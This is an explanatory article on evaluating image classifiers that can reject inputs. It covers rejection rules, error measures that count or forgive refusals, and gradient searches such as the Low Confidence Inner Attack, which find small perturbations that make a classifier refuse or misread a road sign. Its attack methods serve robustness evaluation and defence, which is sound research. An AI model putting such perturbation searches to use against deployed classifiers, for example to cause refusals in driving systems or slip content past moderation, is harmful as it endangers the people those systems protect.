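# Searching for nearby inputs that trigger or evade a classifier's rejection rule

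## Classifiers that may decline to answer, and two ways to make them fail

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might sort photographs of road signs into "stop" and "speed limit 60". An ordinary classifier always picks a class, even when the photograph is blurred or shows something absent from its training data. A *classifier with rejection* may instead return "reject", and the input then goes to a person or a fallback procedure. Papers also call it a selective classifier or a classifier with an abstain option.

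*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and separates two reasons for rejecting an input. The first is ambiguity, where the input lies in a region where the model cannot recover the right class, for instance because two classes overlap there. The second is novelty, where the input is too unlike the training examples. The survey lists people who deliberately construct examples to mislead the classifier as one source of novel inputs.

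To test a classifier, an evaluator can start from an input that the classifier handles correctly and search for a slightly altered copy on which it fails. If the classifier can reject inputs, the evaluator looks for two kinds of failure: naming the wrong class, which is the only way an ordinary classifier can fail, and refusing an input that it should have answered.

### From raw scores to a decision

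Take a classifier with three classes, "speed limit 60", "speed limit 80" and "stop", and give it a clean photograph of a 60 sign. The last layer of the network produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the *logits*; suppose that they come out as 3, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$h_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

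Here the three powers are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*, in this case 0.844. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them. With three classes, the confidence cannot drop below one third, the value it takes when all the logits are equal.

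A *rejection rule* is the test that decides whether the classifier answers. The simplest rule rejects any input for which the classifier's confidence is below a *threshold*. With a threshold of 0.7, the clean sign passes and the classifier answers "speed limit 60".

A threshold such as 0.7 usually comes from clean data, meaning inputs that nobody has tampered with. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, the fullest treatment of the two searches, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten categories such as dogs and ships). They held back 1,000 images from each test set and set the threshold so that the rule rejected 1% of the correctly classified clean images on MNIST, and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. If a network classifies 900 of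 the 1,000 held-back images correctly, a 5% rule puts the threshold just above the 45th lowest confidence among those 900. Misclassified images don't count towards the percentage, so the rule can reject any number of them.

This procedure allows a fair comparison between classifiers, since each refuses the same fraction of clean images. The probabilities need not be accurate, because only the order in which they rank the images affects the result. But the evaluator sets the threshold without using any altered images, so the 1% or 5% refusal rate on clean images does not guarantee how a classifier will behave on images a short distance away from them.

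### Chow's rule and the assumption under it

The reject option predates modern neural networks. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, where worn type and electrical noise degrade the signal. He treated reading as a problem in statistical decision theory, assigned a weight to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The resulting system had one channel for each character plus a "rejection channel". He also considered a second criterion, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, and in a 1970 paper he worked out the trade-off between the two rates.

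Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, a right answer 0, and a rejection *c*. If the most likely class has probability *p*, answering has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so rejecting is better exactly when *p* is below 1 − *c*. A threshold of 0.7 therefore treats a rejection as 0.3 times as bad as a mistake. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state this rule for two classes, with a threshold of at least one half determined by the relative losses from error and rejection. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, point out that with two classes there is no incentive to reject when *c* is one half or more, since guessing does at least as well, and that when *c* is zero the classifier can reject everything without loss.

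In *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) reverse the second criterion. They fix a target accuracy and minimise the number of cases left undecided. Abstaining lets them get an error rate below the Bayes rate, the lowest that any classifier can reach if it must always answer.

Chow's rule is optimal if *p* is the true probability. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of these probabilities, which are usually unknown in real problems. A network's softmax output is an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds suit accidental errors that differ from class to class, but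 it is less clear that they help when someone picks an input because its estimate is badly wrong.

### Four kinds of rejection rule

Chen and colleagues tested rules of four kinds, which differ in what they compute before deciding.

A classifier with a *confidence threshold* rejects an input when its largest softmax probability is too low. An engineer can add the threshold to an existing classifier without changing the network.

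A network with an *extra "reject" class* has one more output than there are real classes, and it rejects any input it assigns to the extra class. It must learn during training which inputs belong there, for example from altered images or simulated outliers.

A *learned correction* uses a small additional network to compute a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the confidence by that number, and applies the threshold to the product. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train this product, the "rectified confidence", to match the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

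A *consistency rule* rejects an input when the predicted class changes somewhere close to it. The rule requires a radius instead of a confidence threshold. Chen and colleagues used the same test on clean images to choose the radius, so that the rule rejected 1% of them on MNIST and 5% on the other two datasets.

The list is not exhaustive. For instance, Kato and colleagues train a rejection function alongside the classifier, and note that such a function can reject inputs that a confidence-based rule would have to accept.

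### Neighbourhoods, budgets and access to the model

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier fail. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel if the image is grey and three if it is in colour, and a *norm* measures the size of a change to that list. Chen and colleagues use the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm, also common, is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

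The *budget*, written ε, is the largest change that the evaluator allows. All inputs within a distance *r* of a given input *x* make up its *neighbourhood*:

$$\mathcal{N}(x, r) = \{x' : d(x', x) \le r\}$$

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues set the budget at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They also tested larger budgets, 0.4 and 16/255, which they had not used in training. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which is hard to see. A budget of 0.3 on MNIST is plainly visible, though the digit generally stays legible. The method depends on this legibility because the evaluator keeps the original image's label for every altered copy.

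A limit on how much an attacker may change an input is meaningful only if the norm is specified. A CIFAR-10 picture holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by 8/255 moves the picture an L2 distance of about 1.74. One of the tests by Pang and colleagues allows an L2 distance of 128/255, or about 0.5. Neither neighbourhood contains the other, since an L2 attacker may concentrate the entire 0.5 in one pixel.

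The evaluator usually has full, or "white-box", access to the model, which Kato and colleagues define as the attacker knowing the model's parameters. With these, the evaluator can compute the logits for any image and apply the rejection rule to them. The evaluator can also compute gradients, which give the rate at which a chosen output would change as each pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network yields all 3,072 rates.

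Even with full access, an evaluator cannot check every neighbour. If each number can take up to 17 values (the original and eight steps either way), a CIFAR-10 picture has as many as 17 to the power 3,072 neighbours. For a linear model, a formula gives the worst neighbour. Moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its weight raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No such formula exists for neural networks in general. Finding adversarial examples for them is NP-hard, as Kato and colleagues note, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case in manageable time. Evaluators therefore use heuristics, most often projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in small steps and stays inside the neighbourhood.

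### One sign, two failures

Suppose an evaluator has found two altered copies of the 60 sign, both within the budget. The logits in the table are invented, but the arithmetic follows the softmax formula.

| Photograph | Logits (60, 80, stop) | Probabilities (60, 80, stop) | Output at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | "Speed limit 60" |
| Altered copy A | 1.6, 1.2, 0 | 0.534, 0.358, 0.108 | Reject |
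| Altered copy B | 0.5, 3, 0 | 0.073, 0.883, 0.044 | "Speed limit 80" |

The classifier rejects copy A, even though 60 is still the most likely class and the car would have read the sign correctly without a rejection rule. Chen and colleagues use this case, a perturbed "speed limit 60" sign in a self-driving system, to argue that rejection has a drawback, because the system may be unable to determine how to react and a human has to step in and adjust the speed. Copy B is the more familiar kind of failure. The classifier accepts the image and reads the sign as 80, with higher confidence than it had on the clean sign.

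The search for a neighbour like A is the *rejection search*, and the search for one like B is the *evasion search*. Chen and colleagues call them the inner attack and the outer attack. They often limit the inner attack to a fraction of the full budget because they think a small change should not lead to a refusal when a correct answer is possible, but refusing may be the best option left for a heavily altered sign.

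Both failures occur on a large scale in practice. Chen and colleagues examined several methods, including confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which trains a network to have low confidence on perturbed images so that a confidence threshold will reject them. On MNIST, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of the clean test images, but for 99.30% of the test points it rejected at least one perturbed version within a perturbation size of 0.02 (about five grey levels out of 255). An evaluation using only clean images would have missed these rejections.

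Pang and colleagues produced the other failure by attacking an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The network classified 0.22% of the attacked images correctly. They then applied a confidence threshold that rejected at most 5% of correctly classified images, and accuracy on the images that passed was 0.18%. The threshold did not help because the network was as confident in its wrong answers as it normally is in its right ones. A network trained on perturbed images did better, but the threshold raised its accuracy only from 53.58% to 57.23%. The attack was designed only to cause misclassification, not specifically to get past a rejection rule.

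The two searches also need different information. A rejection search succeeds when the rule rejects the neighbour, which the evaluator can check without knowing the sign's true class. An evasion search succeeds when the classifier accepts the neighbour and assigns it the wrong class, so the evaluator must know the true class. The classifier's prediction on the clean image can replace the true class only if that prediction was correct. For a rejection search, the evaluator needs the label only to confirm that the classifier handled the starting image correctly.

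Pang and colleagues define "true confidence" as the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For copy B, true confidence is 0.073 and confidence is 0.883. Because the probabilities sum to one, any input with confidence above one half has true confidence above one half if the answer is right and below one half if it is wrong. When Pang and colleagues replaced confidence with true confidence in the experiment on the ordinary network, accuracy on the accepted images rose from 0.18% to 100%. No classifier in use can apply that rule, because it requires the correct label. Consistency rules need no label, because they search around the input for a change in the predicted class.

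## Deciding what counts as a failure

After running both searches on a set of test images, an evaluator must decide which results count against the classifier. An accepted wrong answer always counts, but researchers disagree about whether a rejected neighbour should, and their error measures differ mainly on that point.

### Counting every rejection, or none

Take a test image *x* with correct class *y*. Write *f*(*x*′) for the classifier's output on a neighbour *x*′, and ⊥ for "reject". The *standard robust error* at budget ε is

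$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}\right]$$

The indicator **1**{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. The maximum is therefore 1 if any neighbour within ε gets an output other than the correct class, and the expectation averages this value over the test images. Researchers use this measure for classifiers that always answer. If the classifier can reject inputs, the measure counts a refusal as a mistake, so either altered copy of the 60 sign would be enough to fail the image. Rejection can't lower the error, because replacing a wrong answer with a refusal leaves it unchanged and replacing a right answer with a refusal can raise it.

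Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, lets the classifier reject perturbed inputs for free. Chen and colleagues call this measure the *robust error with detection*:

$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\} \vee \max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

An image counts as a failure if the classifier misclassifies or rejects the clean version, or if it accepts and misclassifies some neighbour within distance ε.

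Tramèr requires a correct answer on the clean image to rule out a classifier that rejects everything. But as Chen and colleagues point out, the classifier may still reject even infinitesimal changes to that image without adding to its error. A classifier that answered correctly on the exact test images and rejected every other input would have an error of zero.

### An adjustable radius

Chen and colleagues put a dial between the two measures. Their *robust error with rejection at α*, where α lies between 0 and 1, is

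$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f,\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\alpha\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\} \vee \max_{x'' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x'') \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

The classifier must classify inputs within distance αε of the original correctly, but it may either classify correctly or reject between αε and ε. With ε = 8/255 and α = 0.25, for example, it must classify an image correctly if no pixel value has changed by more than 2 of the 255 steps. If the largest change is more than 2 steps but at most 8, it may also reject the image.

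At α = 0, the inner neighbourhood shrinks to the clean image and the formula becomes the robust error with detection. At α = 1, the two neighbourhoods coincide and the formula becomes the standard robust error. The value of α has no effect if the classifier never rejects.

The first term of the formula mixes two faults, because an output other than *y* may be a rejection or a wrong class. Proposition 1 in the same paper separates them. A faulty neighbour exists within αε exactly when a rejected one or a misclassified one exists there, so the first maximum splits into two. The maximum over misclassified neighbours within αε is then redundant, since the second term of the formula already covers every misclassified neighbour out to ε. This leaves

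$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f,\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\alpha\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = \bot\} \vee \max_{x'' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x'') \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

The evaluator can therefore measure this error by running a rejection search within αε and an evasion search within ε, and counting the image as a failure if either search succeeds. In practice, a search can miss inputs that would cause a failure, so published errors are lower bounds on the errors defined here.

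The split also saves computation. The evasion search does not involve α, so one run covers every value of α, and if it succeeds on an image, that image needs no rejection search. A rejected neighbour found at a small α also counts at every larger one. Chen and colleagues computed the measure at ten values of α and plotted it as a curve. They chose seven of the ten values between 0.01 and 0.3 because they were mainly interested in rejections close to the clean image.

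### Charging for a rejection by its distance

At any one α, a rejection still counts fully or not at all. To allow for shades in between, Chen and colleagues introduce a *rejection loss* ℓ(*r*), a number between 0 and 1 that gives the cost of rejecting an input at distance *r* from the clean image. The *total robust loss* charges each image for the worst thing that an attacker can bring about within the budget:

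$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \notin \{y,\bot\}\} \vee \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = \bot\}\,\ell(d(x,x'))\right]$$

Here ∨ denotes the larger of two numbers. An accepted wrong answer has a loss of 1 at any distance. The authors concentrate on rejection losses that never rise with distance. An image with no accepted wrong answer in its neighbourhood then has the same loss as its nearest rejected input.

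They work with two shapes. The *step* loss is 1 up to the distance α₀ε and 0 beyond it. The *ramp* loss falls gradually:

$$\ell(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^t$$

With *t* = 1 the ramp is a straight line, and a rejection halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood gets a penalty of 0.5. With *t* = 2 that penalty is 0.25 and with *t* = 4 it is about 0.06, so a larger *t* makes the penalty small at a shorter distance.

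An evaluator who has the curve of errors over α needs no new searches to find the total robust loss. For a step loss, the total is simply the height of the curve at α₀. For a ramp it is

$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell) = t\int_0^1 R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f,\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha$$

The weights *t*(1 − α)^(*t*−1) integrate to one over the range of α, so this is a weighted average of the errors. When *t* = 1, all weights are equal and the average is the area under the curve. As *t* grows, more of the weight falls on small α. The authors recommend publishing the whole curve, because whoever trains or tests a classifier may not know how harmful a refusal will be where the classifier is eventually used.

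### Five images, worked through

Suppose the budget ε is 1 and the test set has five images, all of which the classifier labels correctly when they are clean. The distances in the table are invented.

| Image | Nearest rejected input | Nearest accepted wrong answer | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Linear ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | none | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0.95 |
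| 2 | 0.4 | none | pass | pass | fail | fail | 0.60 |
| 3 | none | none | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | none | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0.10 |
| Error or average loss | | | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.53 |

Image 4 fails at every α because the evasion search finds a wrong answer at distance 0.7, which is within the full budget. Under the linear ramp, its nearest rejected input would carry a penalty of 0.7, but the wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and the larger penalty counts. The other images fail only when αε is at least the distance to their nearest rejected input.

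The same classifier thus has a robust error with detection of 0.2 and a standard robust error of 0.8. The linear ramp gives a loss of (0.95 + 0.60 + 0 + 1 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.53. The area under the curve is also 0.01 + 0.14 + 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.53, since the error is 0.2 for α up to 0.05, 0.4 for α from 0.05 to 0.4, 0.6 for α from 0.4 to 0.9, and 0.8 for α from 0.9 to 1. With *t* = 4 the loss drops to about 0.39, and nearly all of it comes from images 1 and 4.

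The definition of total robust loss also allows a constant rejection cost, as in Chow's rule, although the ramp formula no longer applies because the cost does not fall from 1 to 0. If every rejection has a cost of 0.3, the total is (1 + 3 × 0.3) / 5 = 0.38. This is almost the same as with the steep ramp, but image 5, which the classifier rejects only near the edge of the neighbourhood, now has the same cost as image 1.

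### CCAT under different measures

In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the choice of what counts as a failure matters most for CCAT, the confidence-calibrated training that Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020. On MNIST with the larger budget of 0.4, CCAT's robust accuracy (one minus the robust error) with detection was 75.50%. Two adversarially trained networks with confidence thresholds, the network with an extra reject class and the one with a learned correction all scored 0%. Only the consistency rules did better, at 90.40% and 86.70%.

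That 75.50% does not penalize refusals within 0.02 of the clean image, which affected 99.30% of the test points. These refusals set in abruptly as the distance grows. At α = 0.01, which allows a change of 0.004 or about one grey level, CCAT's error was 0.252, barely above the 0.245 it had when rejection carried no penalty. At α = 0.05, which corresponds to the distance of 0.02, its error was 0.994. By that measure, CCAT does about as badly as the four methods that scored 0%.

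Even the 75.50% figure depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues measured 85.30% with the evasion search that CCAT's inventors had used, and 75.50% with a stronger search of their own. At a budget of 0.3, the same change lowered CCAT's result from 88.50% to 83.20%.

CCAT is an extreme case, but the rejection loss can also reverse the ranking of two sound methods. The next table gives total robust losses (lower is better) on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also pushes the network to give similar outputs on clean and perturbed images.

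| Method | Step, α₀ = 0 | Step, α₀ = 0.1 | Ramp, *t* = 4 | Ramp, *t* = 2 | Ramp, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.168 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.945 | 0.972 |
| Extra reject class | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| TRADES with confidence threshold | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.095 |
| Adversarial training with consistency rule | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.133 | 0.295 |

Chen and colleagues' own consistency rule does best under both step losses and the steepest ramp. It does worse than the plain confidence threshold under the two gentler ramps, with about three times the threshold's loss under the straight line. They explain that small perturbations on MNIST are easy to classify correctly, while their rule tends to reject large ones, and the gentler ramps still penalise those rejections. They mention *t* = 2 as the only exception to their method's lead in the main results,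 but their appendix shows the same reversal at *t* = 1 and *t* = 3.

The network with an extra reject class has the same loss in every column. It rejected none of the clean test images, and raising the penalty for rejecting nearby inputs did not increase its loss, so in this test it behaved like a classifier that cannot reject inputs.

The choice of rejection penalty matters much less on SVHN and CIFAR-10, except for CCAT. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a confidence threshold has a loss of 0.500 when there is no penalty for rejecting perturbed images and 0.515 under the linear ramp. The evasion search succeeds on half of the images, and these count as failures whatever the rejection penalty is.

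### Who pays for a refusal

The argument for not penalizing rejection is that, as Laidlaw (2019) observes in *Playing it Safe*, abstaining on an adversarial example is less harmful than giving a wrong output in many safety-critical applications. Doing well on this measure is still difficult. Tramèr shows that, if computing time is ignored, it is about as hard as classifying adversarial examples correctly at half the perturbation budget.

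*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still takes this view. It describes a detector that refuses suspicious inputs without trying to recover the right class, so success means refusing the adversarial ones. One of its intended uses is content moderation, where somebody alters a forbidden picture just enough for a platform's classifier to miss it. It makes sense not to count a refusal as a failure there, because the person who altered the picture wanted it published and a refusal prevents that.

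Another of its intended uses is autonomous driving, as in the example of the rejected 60 sign. There, the attacker who tampers with a sign is someone other than the person in the car, and may want the classifier to reject it. Chen and colleagues count such a rejection as a denial of service.

Pang and colleagues give another reason not to count every rejected adversarial input as a success. Adversarially trained networks correctly classify more than half of the adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10, so a rule that rejected them all would discard many right answers. They conclude that a rule should reject inputs the classifier would misclassify, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

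The 99.30% for CCAT is strong evidence if the attacker wants to cause refusals. It is weaker evidence about everyday use because it concerns the worst neighbour a search could find, which ordinary camera noise may seldom produce. CCAT refused about as few untouched images as the other methods with a confidence threshold.

If refusals have a cost, we still have to decide whether and how that cost should vary. The framework that Kato and colleagues extend to adversarial training assigns a constant cost *c* to every rejection. (Chen and colleagues nevertheless list their paper among those that let a classifier reject perturbed inputs without penalty.) Chen and colleagues want the cost to fall as the distance from the original image grows, because they think refusing a slightly altered image is less excusable. But a driver who has to take over when the classifier refuses a sign is no better off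 because the sign was heavily altered. A falling cost reflects how avoidable the refusal was more than how much harm it did, and a constant cost may represent the harm more accurately. Chen and colleagues also note that the cost could depend on the input as well as the distance, since refusing a stop sign may be worse than refusing a parking sign.

### Selective risk at fixed coverage

Other measures ignore distance and describe the trade-off between how often a classifier answers and how accurate its answers are. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the accepted inputs. A classifier can usually lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest cases. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) concludes from earlier work that a bound on risk is not enough without a guarantee on coverage.

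One remedy is to compare risks at a fixed coverage. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) ranks the test predictions by confidence, keeps the most confident fraction *c*, defers the rest and measures the error rate among those kept. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, reports the risk at coverages of 0.8 and 0.9. Neither evaluation involves an attacker.

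To measure the same thing under attack, the evaluator replaces each test image *xᵢ* with an attacked copy *xᵢ*ᵃᵈᵛ. Let *gᵢ* be 1 if the rule accepts the copy and 0 if it rejects it, and let *ŷᵢ* be the class with the highest probability on that copy. For *n* images,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i \neq y_i\}}{\sum_i g_i}$$

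*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) proposes evidential adversarial training, a method that aims to minimize selective risk on attacked images while keeping coverage on those images above a chosen level.

Suppose a classifier gets six of ten attacked images right. If its five most confident predictions are all correct, the selective risk at a coverage of 0.5 is zero. If two of the five are wrong, the risk is 0.4, the same as without any rejection. Robust accuracy is 60% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how well the confidence score separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

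Sournac and colleagues found differences of this kind between existing training methods on CIFAR-10. They mainly report the area under the risk-coverage curve and the coverage a classifier can reach at a risk of 5%. In one set of tests, IKL-AT, a recent variant of adversarial training, classified 55.38% of the attacked images correctly, against 52.37% for a strengthened version of TRADES. At a risk of 5%, however, IKL-AT could answer only 23% of the attacked images, against 26% for the TRADES variant. The accuracy gap is about as large as the variation between training runs of the TRADES variant, so this pair alone is weak evidence. But across the whole benchmark, they also found that better robust accuracy did not reliably go with a better ranking of right and wrong answers.

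Fixing the coverage can hide attacks that cause rejections, because the risk then depends only on how the classifier ranks the attacked images by confidence. An attack that lowered every confidence by 0.3 would not change the ranking, so the selective risk at a coverage of 0.8 would stay the same. But if the threshold had been set beforehand on clean images, the same attack might cause the classifier to reject nearly everything. The operator of a real system has to choose the threshold before seeing any attack, and so cannot hold the coverage fixed.

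The choice of attack also matters. Sournac and colleagues rely mainly on AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that try to make a classifier choose a wrong class, but not to make it confident in that choice. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) warns that many detectors that withstand a fixed attack fail against an attacker who knows how they work. A low selective risk on AutoAttack's images therefore doesn't show how the classifier would perform against an attacker who also tried to raise its confidence in wrong answers.

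## Turning output probabilities into an objective that seeks rejection

A rejection search tries to make the classifier reject an input, but the decision itself doesn't show which small changes bring the input closer to rejection. Suppose the classifier rejects when its confidence is below 0.7, and its confidence on the clean photograph of the 60 sign is 0.844. If one pixel gets slightly brighter, the confidence may fall to 0.843, but the output is still "speed limit 60". The decision changes only where the confidence crosses 0.7, so its gradient is zero everywhere else, and a search that followed it would never leave the clean photograph.

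The evaluator therefore needs a *surrogate objective*, a smooth function to optimise in place of the yes-or-no outcome. Ideally, if the neighbourhood contains any input that the rule rejects, the function reaches its best value at such an input.

### Minimising confidence loses nothing

For a confidence threshold, the confidence itself has this property. Write *h*<sub>max</sub>(*x*′) for the confidence on a neighbour *x*′ and θ for the threshold. Then

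$$\text{some } x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,r) \text{ has } h_{\max}(x') < \theta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \min_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,r)} h_{\max}(x') < \theta$$

At least one neighbour is rejected if and only if the least confident neighbour falls below the threshold. An evaluator who could find the exact minimum confidence would therefore always find a rejected neighbour when one exists.

The same minimum also determines whether a rejected neighbour exists at any given threshold. If the lowest confidence in the neighbourhood is 0.62, a rejected neighbour exists for every threshold above 0.62 and for none at or below it. The evaluator can therefore run the search before deciding how many clean images the rule may reject. A real search may miss the minimum and stop at, say, 0.66. This proves that rejection is possible for thresholds above 0.66 but leaves thresholds at or below 0.66 undecided.

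An ordinary adversarial attack instead lowers the probability of the correct class. Of the two altered copies of the 60 sign, it would rank copy B first because B has the lower probability for "speed limit 60", but the classifier accepts B. Ranking by lowest confidence selects copy A, which the rule rejects.

### The Low Confidence Inner Attack

Chen and colleagues call their version of this search the Low Confidence Inner Attack (LCIA). It looks for the neighbour that maximises −log *h*<sub>max</sub>. The logarithm doesn't change which neighbour is best, but they use logarithms in the attacks on every method they test so that the attacks follow the same principles and the comparison is fair.

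Substituting the softmax formula turns the objective into a function of the *k* logits:

$$-\log h_{\max} = \log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{z_i}\Big) - z_{\max}$$

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the powers of *e* are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. The logarithm of the sum is 2.408, and subtracting the largest logit, 2, gives an objective of 0.408. The confidence is *e* to the power −0.408, or 0.665. A confidence threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an objective of 0.357, so the rule would reject this input. The objective ranges from zero, when the confidence is 1, to log *k*, when all *k* classes are equally likely.

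The term *z*<sub>max</sub> causes a difficulty where two logits are equal, because the maximum has a kink there. Those are also the places where a search for low confidence tends to end up, since pushing down the leading class usually raises another until they tie. Chen and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation known as log-sum-exp:

$$z_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\tau z_i}\Big)$$

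The constant τ, set to 100 in the paper, controls how closely the approximation follows the maximum. With logits of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, the first two classes tie at a probability of 0.45 each. If the first class is taken as the maximum, the gradient of the exact objective with respect to the logits is (−0.55, 0.45, 0.10). Following it lowers the first logit and raises the second, which then becomes the new maximum, and the search can alternate between the two. The gradient of the smooth version is (−0.05, −0.05, 0.10), which lowers both tied classes and raises the third. At τ = 100, the smooth version splits the weight between classes only when their logits are within a few hundredths of each other. A gap of 0.05 already gives the leading class more than 99% of the weight.

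It is easy to bound the error from smoothing. The sum contains *k* terms, the largest of which is *e* to the power τ*z*<sub>max</sub>, so the sum lies between that term and *k* times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by τ gives

$$z_{\max} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau}\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\tau z_i}\Big) \;\le\; z_{\max} + \frac{\log k}{\tau}$$

With ten classes and τ = 100, the error is at most 0.023, which would make the confidence look about 2.3% higher than it is. The error reaches this maximum only when all ten classes tie. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, it is smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵. Smoothing never makes the confidence look lower than it is, so a neighbour that appears to be below the threshold is below it. The evaluator also applies the actual rule to whatever the search returns.

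A small τ does more damage. Putting the approximation into the objective and rewriting it in terms of probabilities gives

$$\log\Big(\sum_i e^{z_i}\Big) - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\Big(\sum_i e^{\tau z_i}\Big) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\log\Big(\sum_i h_i^{\tau}\Big)$$

At τ = 1, the sum on the right is the sum of the probabilities, which is always one, so the objective is zero for every input and gives the search no direction. Leaving out τ has the same effect. At τ = 2, the objective depends on the sum of the squared probabilities, and as τ grows, the largest probability dominates.

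LCIA was the only rejection search used in the tests of networks with a confidence threshold, so it produced both CCAT's steep losses on MNIST and the almost flat losses of TRADES under the step penalties. CCAT's training lowers confidence on perturbed images, which makes rejected inputs easier for LCIA to find. The CCAT result also makes it less likely that TRADES did well only because LCIA is a weak search, although LCIA could still have missed nearby inputs that the TRADES network rejects.

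### A model that can be solved exactly

No search is needed for a linear classifier with two classes. Let the *margin* *m* be the logit of the correct class minus the other logit. Suppose *m* is 2 on the clean image and the absolute values of the weights that determine it add up to 4. Changing every pixel by at most *r* can then lower *m* by up to 4*r*, by the formula for linear models given earlier.

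The confidence depends only on the size of the margin:

$$h_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|m|}}$$

It is 0.881 on the clean image. With a threshold of 0.8, the rule rejects when the margin is between −log 4 and log 4, or about −1.386 and 1.386. To bring the margin from 2 down to 1.386 takes a change of 0.614 / 4 = 0.153 per pixel, so rejection becomes possible just beyond that radius. To make the classifier accept the wrong class, the margin has to reach −1.386, which takes 3.386 / 4 = 0.847. In general, with the sum of the absolute weights written ‖*w*‖₁,

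$$r_{\text{reject}} = \frac{m - L}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad r_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{m + L}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad L = \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

Without a rejection rule, the classifier would make its first mistake just beyond a radius of 0.5, where the margin is zero. The threshold moves the nearest accepted mistake outwards from there by 0.347, but it also puts the nearest refusal 0.347 inside that radius. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 puts the nearest refusal at 0.288 and the nearest accepted mistake at 0.712. In this model, raising the threshold moves the nearest accepted mistake farther away by the same distance that it brings the nearest refusal closer.

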